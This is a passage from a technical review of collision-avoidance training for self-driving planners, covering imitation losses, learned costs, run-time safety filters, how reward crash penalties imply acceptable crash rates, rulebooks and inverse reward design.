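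| M3 | M2 with less imitation | 0.5 | 1 | about half the time | always |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 0 or 1 at random | 1 | 10% | always |

M4's collision rate of 10% means that it collided in two of the 20 variations. Bansal and colleagues point out that in the hardest variations the car approaches too fast to steer around the obstacle in time, so the figure is useful only for comparing models. In the third situation, the car came up behind a slower one, and M3 did better than M4. In the two variations with the largest difference in speed, M4 grazed the left edge of the road while steering around the slower car. Some other models braked to a standstill and stayed there.

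As the single-pixel estimate would suggest, M2 did no better than M1 against the parked car, because imitation outweighs the collision loss at equal weights. The gap between M3 and M4 is harder to explain. Dropout in M4 gives imitation a weight of 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages to M3's weight of 0.5. Over many examples, the two versions therefore minimize the same average loss, so the difference must come from the randomness of dropout or from chance. Bansal and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell whether the gap would be as large if both models were retrained.

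No version combines the environment losses with undisturbed data, so the experiment does not directly test the claim that the collision loss has little effect without artificial crashes. The experiment also adds all five environment losses at once, so the collision loss may account for only part of the improvement. The results do support the conclusion that disturbed examples, penalties and a reduced role for imitation work better together than imitation alone, even though M4 predicts recorded human driving less accurately than M0.

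These results date from 2018, and Bansal and colleagues considered M4 not yet fully competitive with conventional planning programs, although it did drive a real car. Developers still train planners to avoid the same kinds of failure. The planner in *SilentWAM* (2026) learns first by imitation, then from simulator rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground and making progress. A collision counts against a path only if the car is at fault, which an overlap in pixels cannot show.

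### Ranking the human path above colliding ones

When a disturbed example ends in a crash, imitation trains the planner to copy the example while the penalty trains it to avoid the crash. A planner that compares paths avoids this conflict because developers can use crashes only as examples of bad paths.

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner of this type from Uber's self-driving group and the University of Toronto, first presented in 2019. A network takes laser scans and a map and assigns a penalty to every position around the car, at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. The planner then generates many paths the car could physically drive and selects the one with the lowest total penalty.

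No recording contains the correct costs, so the network learns them by comparison. For each recorded drive, the training program generates alternative paths as negative examples and calculates for each one, at each time step,

[c(human) − c(other) + d + γ]₊

Here c(human) and c(other) are the costs of the two positions and d is the distance between them. The term γ is a fixed penalty that applies only if the alternative path hits a vehicle or breaks a traffic rule at that moment. The brackets with the plus sign replace negative results with zero. The program sums the results over the time steps and trains the network on the alternative with the highest total.

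If the human position has a cost of 10 and a harmless alternative 3 meters away has a cost of 12, the loss is 10 − 12 + 3 = 1, and it disappears once the alternative's cost reaches 13. If the alternative involves a collision and γ is, for illustration, 20, the loss is 21, and the network has to raise the alternative's cost to 33 to eliminate it. The penalty thus sets how much higher the cost of a colliding path must be than that of the human path. The penalty is the same for running a red light as for a collision, so this method doesn't grade crashes by severity either.

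Zeng and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenes and counted how often its path would have overlapped another vehicle within three seconds. The other vehicles followed the recording and could not react.

| Planner | Collisions within 2 s | Collisions within 3 s | Distance from the human path after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs with γ | 0.09% | 0.78% | 2.35 m |
| Learned costs without γ | 0.29% | 1.40% | not given |
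| Plain imitation | 0.55% | 1.72% | 1.92 m |
| Hand-written costs | 0.22% | 2.21% | 2.99 m |

Adding the penalty lowers the collision rate at three seconds from 1.40% to 0.78%. This is clearer evidence for the value of a collision penalty than the ChauffeurNet comparison because only that term changed, though the test involved no actual driving.

The last row shows that hand-written knowledge can also perform badly. For that version, Zeng and colleagues replaced the learned costs with a map that assigns 0 to the roads ahead, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else. It did better than plain imitation at two seconds but worse at three. Adding a single penalty while training a network to learn the other costs from people worked much better than writing all the costs by hand.

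Later planners in this family give collisions a more distinct role. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) has the network predict which areas other road users will occupy and uses the prediction directly as a planning cost, so the planner cannot detect a cyclist and still treat the cyclist's space as free. *QuAD* (2024) separates the collision cost from all other costs and gives it its own safety margin, which depends only on whether a candidate path hits something.

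### Distance penalties and altered scenes

An overlap loss is zero for a path that passes a cyclist with 5 centimeters to spare. A distance penalty starts earlier. If d is the gap to the nearest road user and δ is the smallest gap the developers want, a simple version is

penalty = max(0, δ − d)

If δ is 1 meter, the penalty is 0.7 for passing at 30 centimeters, 0.1 at 90 centimeters and zero beyond a meter. VAD, a planner that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, uses penalties of this kind for other road users and for the edge of the road. These penalties apply to near misses, which are much more common in ordinary recordings than crashes, so they depend less on artificial collisions. But someone has to choose δ, and a one-meter threshold penalizes good driving on a narrow street where careful drivers pass parked cars at half a meter.

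PLUTO, a planner from 2024, uses a different kind of negative example. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), PLUTO's developers alter recorded scenes by removing the vehicle in front or inverting the traffic light. They then use contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent some inputs as similar and others as different. If a driver braked for a car ahead and the software deletes that car, the braking no longer makes sense, so the network learns to treat the altered scene as different from the original. *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024) describes the purpose as reducing causal confusion, in which a network predicts an action from the wrong cue, as in the stop-sign example. The developers supply knowledge of what matters in a scene. This makes the planner more likely to respond to the car in front, but it gives the planner no information about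 how bad a collision would be.

Some researchers doubt that planners need so much hand-written knowledge. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared designs on nuPlan, a public benchmark with closed-loop tests. They found that their planner, PlanTF, which relies purely on imitation, could compete with the best methods that use hand-crafted rules. They also report that it generalized better to rare situations. This is a reason not to credit penalties with improvements that better inputs and data would also bring. However, PlanTF still used some of its developers' knowledge, because its training included data they had artificially altered to reduce compounding errors. Cheng's next planner, PLUTO, added the contrastive examples and a rule-based safety check.

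### Checking the path before the car follows it

All these methods change the network and then rely on it to apply what it has learned. Developers can instead leave the network unchanged and add a run-time filter. While the car is driving, the filter checks each path the network proposes against the same rules about collisions and road edges. Developers can read and change these rules without retraining the network. But the filter depends on what the car's sensors detect at that moment, whereas a training penalty can use the recorded positions of everyone in the scene.

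Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, built an early version in the CARLA simulator. Their safety controller calculates an index for each surrounding vehicle,

φ = D − d² − α × (rate at which d grows)

where d is a measure of distance and D and α are constants. A positive index means danger. With D = 100 and α = 10, for example, a vehicle at a distance of 12 that keeps its distance gives 100 − 144 = −44, which is safe. If it is approaching at 5 per second, the index is −44 + 50 = 6. The controller then looks for the smallest change to the steering and acceleration that makes the index fall.

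Adding the controller raised the success rate at a roundabout from 84% to 96% and the average distance between collisions from 3.95 to 8.88 kilometers in the town used for training. Adding noise to the training drives, so that they included recoveries, had helped more at the roundabout, raising the success rate from 12% to 84%. One remaining failure was a collision with a fence. Chen and colleagues explain that their model has "no concept of collision" and suggest training it with penalties for hitting obstacles. Their safety index covers only the surrounding road users it receives as input, which would explain why the controller did not prevent the crash.

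Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, took a filter onto public roads. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division that had belonged to Lyft before it became part of Toyota's Woven Planet. Their planner learned from 300 hours of human driving, and each path it proposed went through the following steps:

1. Check whether the car can physically follow the path, using limits on acceleration, curvature and how abruptly they change.
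2. Check whether the path runs a red light or stop sign, violates the right of way or leaves the drivable surface.
3. Check whether it overlaps the predicted positions of other road users or comes too close to them in distance or time.
4. If it passes every check, follow it.
5. If it fails any check, generate simple alternatives that stay in the lane and keep the current speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop.
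6. Discard the alternatives that fail the checks and follow the one closest to the original path.

In simulation, the filter cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and sudden braking by 92%. More training data reduced collisions only slowly, but the filter kept them close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. This supports the idea that knowledge about collisions is easier to write down than to learn from people who avoid them. The remaining rate is about a thousand times the human rate of roughly 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, though the two are not directly comparable because the simulation counted any approach within 5 centimeters of an obstacle or road boundary as a collision.

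Vitelli and colleagues also tested the system with safety drivers on more than 150 miles of San Francisco streets, where the filter was in control about 7.9% of the time. The test shows that the system can handle city traffic, but it provides almost no information about the system's crash rate, because human drivers would be expected to have only 0.0006 crashes over that distance.

The filter also caught errors that came from the recovery examples. Near traffic lights, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles, which Vitelli and colleagues attribute to the artificial disturbances in its training. In other rejected paths, the planner cut corners or underestimated the size of large vehicles. In one failure, the planner had brought the car close to the dividing line, which no check prohibited, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The filter intervened too late to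 ensure a comfortable gap.

PLUTO uses a less strict filter. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) explains that the planner proposes several paths, each with a confidence score, and simulates how the car would follow them. It rates the results for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, then combines this rating with the network's confidence to select a path. Unlike SafetyNet's yes-or-no checks, the combined score allows a trade-off between what people usually do and what rates well.

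### Filters that end in stops

A filter that rejects a path must replace it with another action, and the easiest is braking. SafetyNet's filter increased passive driving by 29.5%, measured by how often the simulated car was behind the recorded one and more than 5 meters per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures that price on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 simulated routes, half of which contain unusual hazards. Its filter gives each proposed path a score:

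score = NC × DAC × VRU × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK)/12

- NC is 0 if the path hits anything within the checking period and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- VRU is 0 if the path comes too close in time to hitting a pedestrian and 1 otherwise.
- TTC is 0 if the path comes too close in time to hitting any road user and 1 otherwise.
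- EP measures progress, from 0 to 1.
- LK is 1 if the path ends near the center of a lane and 0 otherwise.

The filter accepts paths that score at least 0.43. A path that comes too close to a vehicle but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12 ≈ 0.58 and passes. If it comes equally close to a pedestrian, VRU is 0 and the filter rejects it. The filter also checks at least 3 seconds ahead for pedestrians but may check only 1.5 seconds ahead for vehicles. Its developers specified this distinction between road users, which ChauffeurNet's collision loss lacks.

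AutoAgent0's developers tested the filter on SparseDriveV2, a driving network that they did not retrain. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. When the filter rejected a path, the car could only brake, so it sometimes avoided a crash by stopping but then never continued. Six other run-time safeguards also lowered the success rate on a subset of the routes, from 63.8% to between 46.3% and 61.3%. AutoAgent0's developers adapted and configured the other safeguards, so the comparison may not show them at their best.

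Changing the acceptance threshold shows the trade-off. The developers ran the full system, which can also plan its way out of a blockage, on 34 routes. The collision counts below are the published rates multiplied by the number of routes.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
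| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

At a threshold of 0.60, the filter rejects every path that comes too close to another road user, and at 0.84 it also rejects every path that ends too far from the center of a lane. The strictest setting prevents all collisions but leaves the car stranded on 12 of 34 routes. The small differences around 0.43 are probably noise, since a slightly stricter threshold should not raise the number of collisions from two to five. The increase in stranded cars at the strictest thresholds is much clearer.

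AutoAgent0 reduces the number of stops in two ways. First, it detects the surroundings better, so the filter rejects fewer paths unnecessarily. Together, the better detection and the filter bring the success rate to 74.0%, with 0.050 collisions per route. Second, when the filter still rejects every path, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret camera images chooses a maneuver from a fixed list, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left, and the filter checks the resulting path. This raises the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions also rise, to 0.145 per route, because a car moving past an obstacle can hit things that a stopped car would not. The simulation pauses while the model answers, which typically takes several seconds, so the results do not show that a car in moving traffic could recover this way.

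## Deciding how bad a crash should count

AutoAgent0's strictest filter prevented every collision but often left the car stranded. A developer who wants the car to keep moving has to accept some risk of a crash, and deciding how much takes more than knowing that crashes are bad. In a reward function, the acceptable risk depends on how large the crash penalty is relative to the reward for progress. The penalty can decide a single move, as in the overtaking example, and it also determines how safely a car must drive before driving is worth more than staying parked.

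### Turning a penalty into a crash rate

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a test that converts a reward function into an acceptable crash rate. They compare three outcomes: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it drives halfway and crashes. If arriving scores best and crashing scores worst, there is some probability p of arriving at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

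score(parked) = p × score(arrives) + (1 − p) × score(crashes)

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometer, deducts 1,000 for a crash and gives a parked car 0. On a 10-kilometer trip, arriving scores 100 and crashing halfway scores 50 − 1,000 = −950. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 950(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 950/1,050 ≈ 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 kilometers and the failed one covers 5, so the indifference point is one crash per 100 kilometers.

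The length of the trip cancels out. Whenever a parked car scores 0 and the reward is proportional to distance,

kilometers per crash at the indifference point = crash penalty / reward per kilometer

Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or roughly one every 400,000 kilometers. With a reward of 10 per kilometer, the crash penalty has to be 400,000 × 10 = 4,000,000 for driving to be worthwhile only at that level of safety or better. A penalty of 1,000 is 4,000 times too small for this standard.

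The indifference point also depends on the parked car's score. If the reward function deducts 100 from a car that never arrives, the indifference point in the example falls from 100 to 47.5 kilometers per crash, with the same crash penalty.

### What published rewards imply

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the rules for ending a drive, so Knox's team got many of the details by writing to the researchers. A crash seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to driving halfway and crashing than to staying parked.

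The study's appendix gives enough detail to work out how small some of the penalties were. For five of the seven, the table shows the crash penalty divided by the reward the car earns while driving, at the speeds Knox and colleagues assumed. It leaves out smaller terms, such as rewards for overtaking, as well as separate penalties for entering the wrong lane or the sidewalk.

| Task and year | Crash penalty | Reward while driving | Distance that earns the penalty back |
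|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 0.00002 for total damage | 1 per meter | 0.02 mm |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 60 every 0.1 s at 60 km/h | 2.8 m |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 4.9 every 0.1 s at 18 km/h | 1.0 m |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 1 every 0.033 s at 80 km/h | 7.4 m |
| City driving, 2020 | 1 | 1 every 0.1 s at 30 km/h | 0.8 m |

Of the other two, one came from a racing video game and had no crash penalty. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The other deducted 50 points for a crash, but a car that stood still until time ran out lost about 3,700 points, mostly for being slower than the desired speed.

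These rewards still discourage crashing to some extent, because a crash ends the drive and the car earns nothing afterwards. At 1 point per meter, a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometer trip misses out on 500 points, while one that crashes 10 meters before the destination misses out on only 10. The penalty therefore almost disappears toward the end of every trip.

Two reward functions passed the first comparison. One, for crossing an intersection, deducted 10 for a crash and paid 1 for getting across. Its indifference point is about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometers. The other, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of one crash every 1.02 kilometers. On Knox and colleagues' assumptions, it gives −31 for arriving, −120 for staying parked and about −2,342 for crashing. (Their appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the formula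 they state gives −2,342, and only that value leads to their published result.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's police-reported crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers before driving scored worse than staying parked.

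The ratios are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several tasks, and because a simulator registers bumps that nobody would report to the police. An indifference point also does not predict how often a trained car will crash. A car that maximizes its reward avoids any crash it can by giving up less reward than the penalty would take away, and in an easy simulation that may be nearly all of them. However, these rewards favor progress when it conflicts with safety, and the ratios are so extreme that no reasonable change to the assumptions would bring the rewards close to human standards.

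How researchers choose the numbers helps explain the result. Eight teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained a car with it, looked at how the car drove and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The final penalty is therefore whatever made one learning algorithm work in one simulator after a certain amount of training, not anyone's judgment of how bad a crash is. When researchers later compare several algorithms on the same reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

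### The case for a low penalty

Researchers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training, so if the penalty is large, it learns that it scores better by staying still. It then never gets the driving practice it needs to improve.

With a reward of 10 per kilometer, driving beats standing still only while the penalty stays below these limits:

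| Distance the policy drives per crash | Highest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 |
| 100 km | 1,000 |
| 10,000 km | 100,000 |
| 400,000 km | 4,000,000 |

A beginner that crashes every kilometer would have to become 400,000 times safer before it gained anything from moving under the penalty of 4,000,000.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports this kind of failure in two of its comparison systems, which received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Both learned to drive at close to zero speed or not move at all. Neither system was rewarded for progress, so even the smallest penalty would have made parking the best choice. The result therefore doesn't show that a large penalty is harmful when progress is also rewarded. In another, more relevant comparison system, the reward included other aims, but the large safety penalties outweighed them and the car often drove too cautiously.

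Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck in this way, but they argue that the penalty should not stay low as a result. Developers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well because it was trained to imitate human drivers. They can also start with a low penalty and raise it as the policy improves, until it reaches the value they believe is right. The low values then serve only as a training aid, and the finished policy is optimized for the full penalty. In the nine tested rewards, the low penalties were final.

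Knox and colleagues did not run this schedule and leave a demonstration to future work. In *LearningFlow* (2025), a language model helps design the reward during training. In a sample answer from the very start of training, it gives the opposite advice on the first step, recommending a collision penalty large enough to discourage risky maneuvers. This recommendation is not an experimental result, and a penalty large enough for a beginner in a simulator may still be far below the human-level figure.

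*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a car can learn to drive safely with a crash penalty of zero. Its reward scores every moment of driving between 0 and 1, with guidance about upcoming risks, and the car receives nothing after a collision, so the loss of future reward acts as the penalty. This is good evidence that a car can learn to avoid crashes without a large explicit penalty. The question of how much a crash counts remains, because the answer now depends on how much more driving the car would otherwise be expected to do.

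### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Knox and colleagues' test on newer reward functions, and the closest work addresses other questions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups the reward terms that researchers have used in CARLA by purpose. One is a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) examines what trained driving networks attend to. Networks rewarded for navigation attended up to twice as much to the planned route as networks that were also penalized for getting close to other road users. Penalties based on the time left before a collision increased attention to other road users, even when no collision was near. These results show that the reward affects which parts of the scene the network uses, but they don't show how much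 risk the car will take.

Some recent reward functions are simple enough to test by hand. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers with 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 each time they collide or leave the road. A driver that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one, so the reward passes the first comparison. A driver that arrives three times for every four crashes scores the same as a parked one. Drivers in this simulation can also continue after a collision, so one that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked.

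*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) assigns 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. If only these final scores counted, the car would average more than 0 as long as it hit a pedestrian on fewer than 62.5% of trips and arrived on the rest (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). The method may restrain the car in other ways, since its stated purpose is to control the risk of rare events.

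In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward covers 3.2 seconds of driving at a time, in 32 steps. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a meter, the whole stretch scores −5 and the program counts no later reward. Each step is worth 1% less than the one before it, so if ideal driving earns 1 per step, all future driving is worth at most 100. A crash can therefore reduce the total by at most about 105, which is the undiscounted reward for 10.5 seconds of ideal driving. Such discounting is standard in reinforcement learning because it makes training easier, but it also limits how much the loss of future driving can deter a crash, and beyond that limit only the explicit penalty can make a crash count for more.

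These calculations cover only three rewards, but they show that small penalties remained in use after Knox and colleagues published their criticism.

### Grading crashes by severity

A single penalty for all crashes also leaves out differences in severity. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the most common formula penalizes a slight bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

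Some developers scale the penalty by speed. The reward for driving through crowds, the strictest in Knox and colleagues' test, uses

crash penalty = 1,000 × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the car's speed in meters per second. The square matches the physics, because kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed, and the 0.5 ensures that contact at a crawl still costs something. A crash costs about 5,500 at 5 miles per hour and about 80,400 at 20, so the car has a strong reason to brake even when it can't avoid the impact. ChauffeurNet's overlap loss, by contrast, was higher for the slower car.

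Scaling makes some crashes count more than others, but it does not set how large the penalties are overall. If we use the 20-mile-per-hour crash in Knox and colleagues' calculation and change nothing else, the indifference point rises from 1.02 to only about 36 kilometers per crash. The formula also uses only the car's own speed, so a car that has almost stopped in front of an oncoming truck would get the minimum penalty of about 500, however hard the truck hits it.

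*CRAFT* (2026), a method for improving a trained policy in simulation, also penalizes fast impacts more heavily. It penalizes only the first collision in each simulated path, so a car that scrapes along a wall is not penalized again at every moment of contact. Other rewards grade crashes by what the car hits. The 2018 city-driving reward in the table deducted 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree or pole. Abouelazm and colleagues favor impact speed because developers can obtain it easily, whereas the damage a simulator calculates is very hard to determine on a real road.

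They also recommend a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as one that grows as the time to a possible collision shrinks. Knox and colleagues are wary of such terms. A near miss harms nobody, so penalizing it guides how the car drives instead of measuring the outcome. They call this reward shaping and found it in 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalized every lane change, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Both positions are reasonable, since near misses, unlike crashes, are common enough to learn from, but a shaping term with too much weight can make the car worse at avoiding the harm it was meant to prevent. Knox and colleagues suggest that developers write shaping rewards separately from outcome rewards, so that they can check the finished policy against outcomes alone.

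### Money as the unit

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that developers no longer have to invent weights for time, fuel, repairs and injuries. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. That is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, which would prevent one expected death.

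At one fatal crash per 91 million miles, with one death in each, the risk of death in ordinary human driving costs about 13 cents per mile. Suppose, for illustration, that a trip is worth $2 per mile to the passenger. If only deaths count, the trip's value equals the cost of its risk at one death per 5.8 million miles, about 16 times the human rate. Counting injuries and damage would make the standard stricter, but putting an official price on a life does not automatically require human-level safety. The calculation compares a trip's value with its risk, while the public may judge a robot by whether it drives at least as well as the person it replaces.

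A price has the advantage that developers can justify it without looking at how training went. They still have to decide whose gains and losses to include, because the passenger gets most of the benefit and a pedestrian bears part of the risk. They also have to avoid counting the same harm twice, which would happen if the reward included both a collision penalty and the full cost of repairs.

Progress is also hard to value. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and declines the rest. A reward proportional to distance gives both the same average score, but most passengers would much prefer the second. A mistake in the reward for progress changes the acceptable crash rate just as much as a mistake in the crash penalty.

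### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Developers can try to avoid the exchange rate by ranking their aims. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores a possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

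For example, suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. Because the rules are ranked, developers don't have to decide how many illegal crossings are as bad as one collision.

Each rule's score can still reflect how severe a violation is. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid an impact will at least slow down. This measure is better than a penalty based on the car's own speed because it counts only harm to people.

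Their treatment of fault is more controversial. They rank collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those that others cause, so if the only way around the obstacle leads into an oncoming vehicle, the car hits the obstacle in its lane. Because the ranking has no exceptions, the car would also choose a severe crash that is someone else's fault over a light scrape that is its own.

Rankings also handle small probabilities badly. Censi and colleagues define their rules for outcomes, but a planner has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Every trip carries some risk of a collision. If avoiding collisions comes first and any reduction in risk counts, the car should stay parked, because progress ranks lower and can never make up for the added risk. In the indifference test, the required distance per crash is infinite.

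To get the car moving, developers have to ignore risks below some threshold, so they still have to choose a number, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system with four ranked aims that needs a manually tuned threshold for each. They expect rulebooks to handle such trade-offs better and without thresholds. That may be true when the outcomes are known, but when they are uncertain, developers still have to decide how small a chance of a crash the planner may ignore. Rulebooks also allow developers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and those weights need the same justification as any others.

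The approach works best where people agree on the order, as with collisions and double lines. It also lets developers leave an order unspecified. Censi and colleagues give the example of a blocked lane, where a car can pass close to the obstacle or leave its lane to keep its distance. Their basic rulebook ranks both options above staying blocked but does not rank them against each other, so a regulator or a local team can decide that order later.

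### Asking people about imagined drives

A further possibility is to show people dangerous behavior and learn the reward from their reactions. Since crash-free recordings contain no such behavior, a program has to invent it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method named ReQueST that works as follows:

1. Train a model of how the environment reacts to actions, for example from random driving.
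2. Use the model to generate imagined sequences of behavior that would be useful to ask about.
3. Have a person label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several networks to predict the labels, and repeat with new sequences.
5. Train or plan the final behavior using the learned reward.

The program looks for four kinds of sequence: those on which the networks disagree, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low one, and those unlike any so far. Sequences with a high predicted reward help to expose mistakes, because the person may see that the behavior is useless or dangerous. Those with a low predicted reward supply examples of unsafe states.

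In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without entering one, and its agent never fell into the trap. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on behavior the agent had produced in the training environment. They never learned where the trap was, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In a simple car-racing game, leaving out the sequences with low predicted reward hurt performance the most, because the car rarely left the road in a way that gave the networks much useful training data.

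This is promising evidence that imagined failures can teach a program to recognize danger. But in the experiments, programs with access to the correct labels answered all the questions in place of human users, so the results don't show how reliably people would judge such scenes. In the racing game, the invented sequences also became hard to understand unless the researchers kept them close to realistic driving. A model trained only on safe driving may not generate a realistic crash at all.

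The more serious limitation for the value gap is that the labels contain no amounts. A person marks a state as unsafe, and the researchers decide how large the penalty is. On the map, they set an unsafe state at −10 and a good one at 1. In the racing game, they chose −1 and 10 to stop the car from driving too cautiously. The ratio of penalty to reward differs by a factor of 100 between the two, and users had no part in setting it. Reddy and colleagues note that the method could also learn numerical rewards directly, but people would then have to supply numbers for crashes, which is the original difficulty.

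Comparisons between risky options could provide some of the missing information, just as a driver's refusal to overtake sets a minimum for how bad a crash must be. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score drives consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two drives is better. Their test relies on such judgments, and developers can apply it to either a learned reward or a written one.

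### Treating a written reward as evidence

All these methods produce a reward that the car then maximizes as if it were correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the program instead treat a written reward as evidence of what the reward's author wanted, and only for the situations the author had in mind.

In one example, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer prefers dirt paths to grass and writes a reward accordingly. She never thinks of lava, because there is none in the environment where she tests the robot. If lava appears later, a robot that takes the reward literally may walk through it. A reward that heavily penalized lava would have produced the same behavior during testing, so her choice of reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

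Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a calculation. Let w be a possible set of true weights, one for each feature of the environment, and let φ be the amount of each feature that the robot encounters on average in the test environment when it follows the written reward. The probability of w is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before anyone saw the written reward. w·φ is the score that the resulting behavior would get under those weights, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other behavior would have scored. If no path in the test environment contains lava, the weight for lava is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the fraction, and every value for it remains as likely as it was at the start.

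Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this with cautious planning. The robot draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the path that does best when it scores each step with the worst of them. Planning for the average would ignore the uncertainty by treating the average weights as certain. In their simulated maps, the cautious robot avoided lava far better than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on raw measurements. Both robots did worse when the terrain first passed through a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did so because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot faced a harder calculation, because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched behavior planned on the classified terrain, and also work out how uncertain those weights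 were.

A developer might tune a reward on an empty highway, where a crash penalty of 10 and one of 10,000 produce the same behavior. Inverse reward design would treat both values as possible. In the overtaking example, the cautious planner would use the penalty of 10,000 and stay behind. The same reasoning applies to the penalties that Knox and colleagues examined. Researchers had tuned them by trial and error in particular simulators, so the values are evidence of what works in those simulators but little evidence of what would work on a real street.

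The method does not supply the missing number either, because someone has to specify the range of possible weights, and a cautious planner acts on the worst of them. If the range includes a crash penalty of 10 million, the car will not accept a crash risk above one in two million for a gain of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. They tested the method only on small maps, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. The calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which would be far more demanding for a city street.

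They think the next step is to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method to do this. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method infers the true reward from all of them together. A developer could write one reward for an empty highway and another for a street outside a school. Only the second would provide evidence about the value of avoiding a child, and only if the developer had watched the simulated car in situations where it could hit a child.

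## Finding and constructing dangerous situations

A penalty for hitting a child has little effect on a car that never comes close to hitting one in training. Developers cannot endanger people to record such situations, so they pick out the most difficult moments in their recordings, alter recorded traffic until it becomes dangerous, or generate dangerous scenes with a neural network. The further a scene departs from what a fleet recorded, the more developers have to supply themselves, including the car's correct response.

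### Selecting difficult recordings

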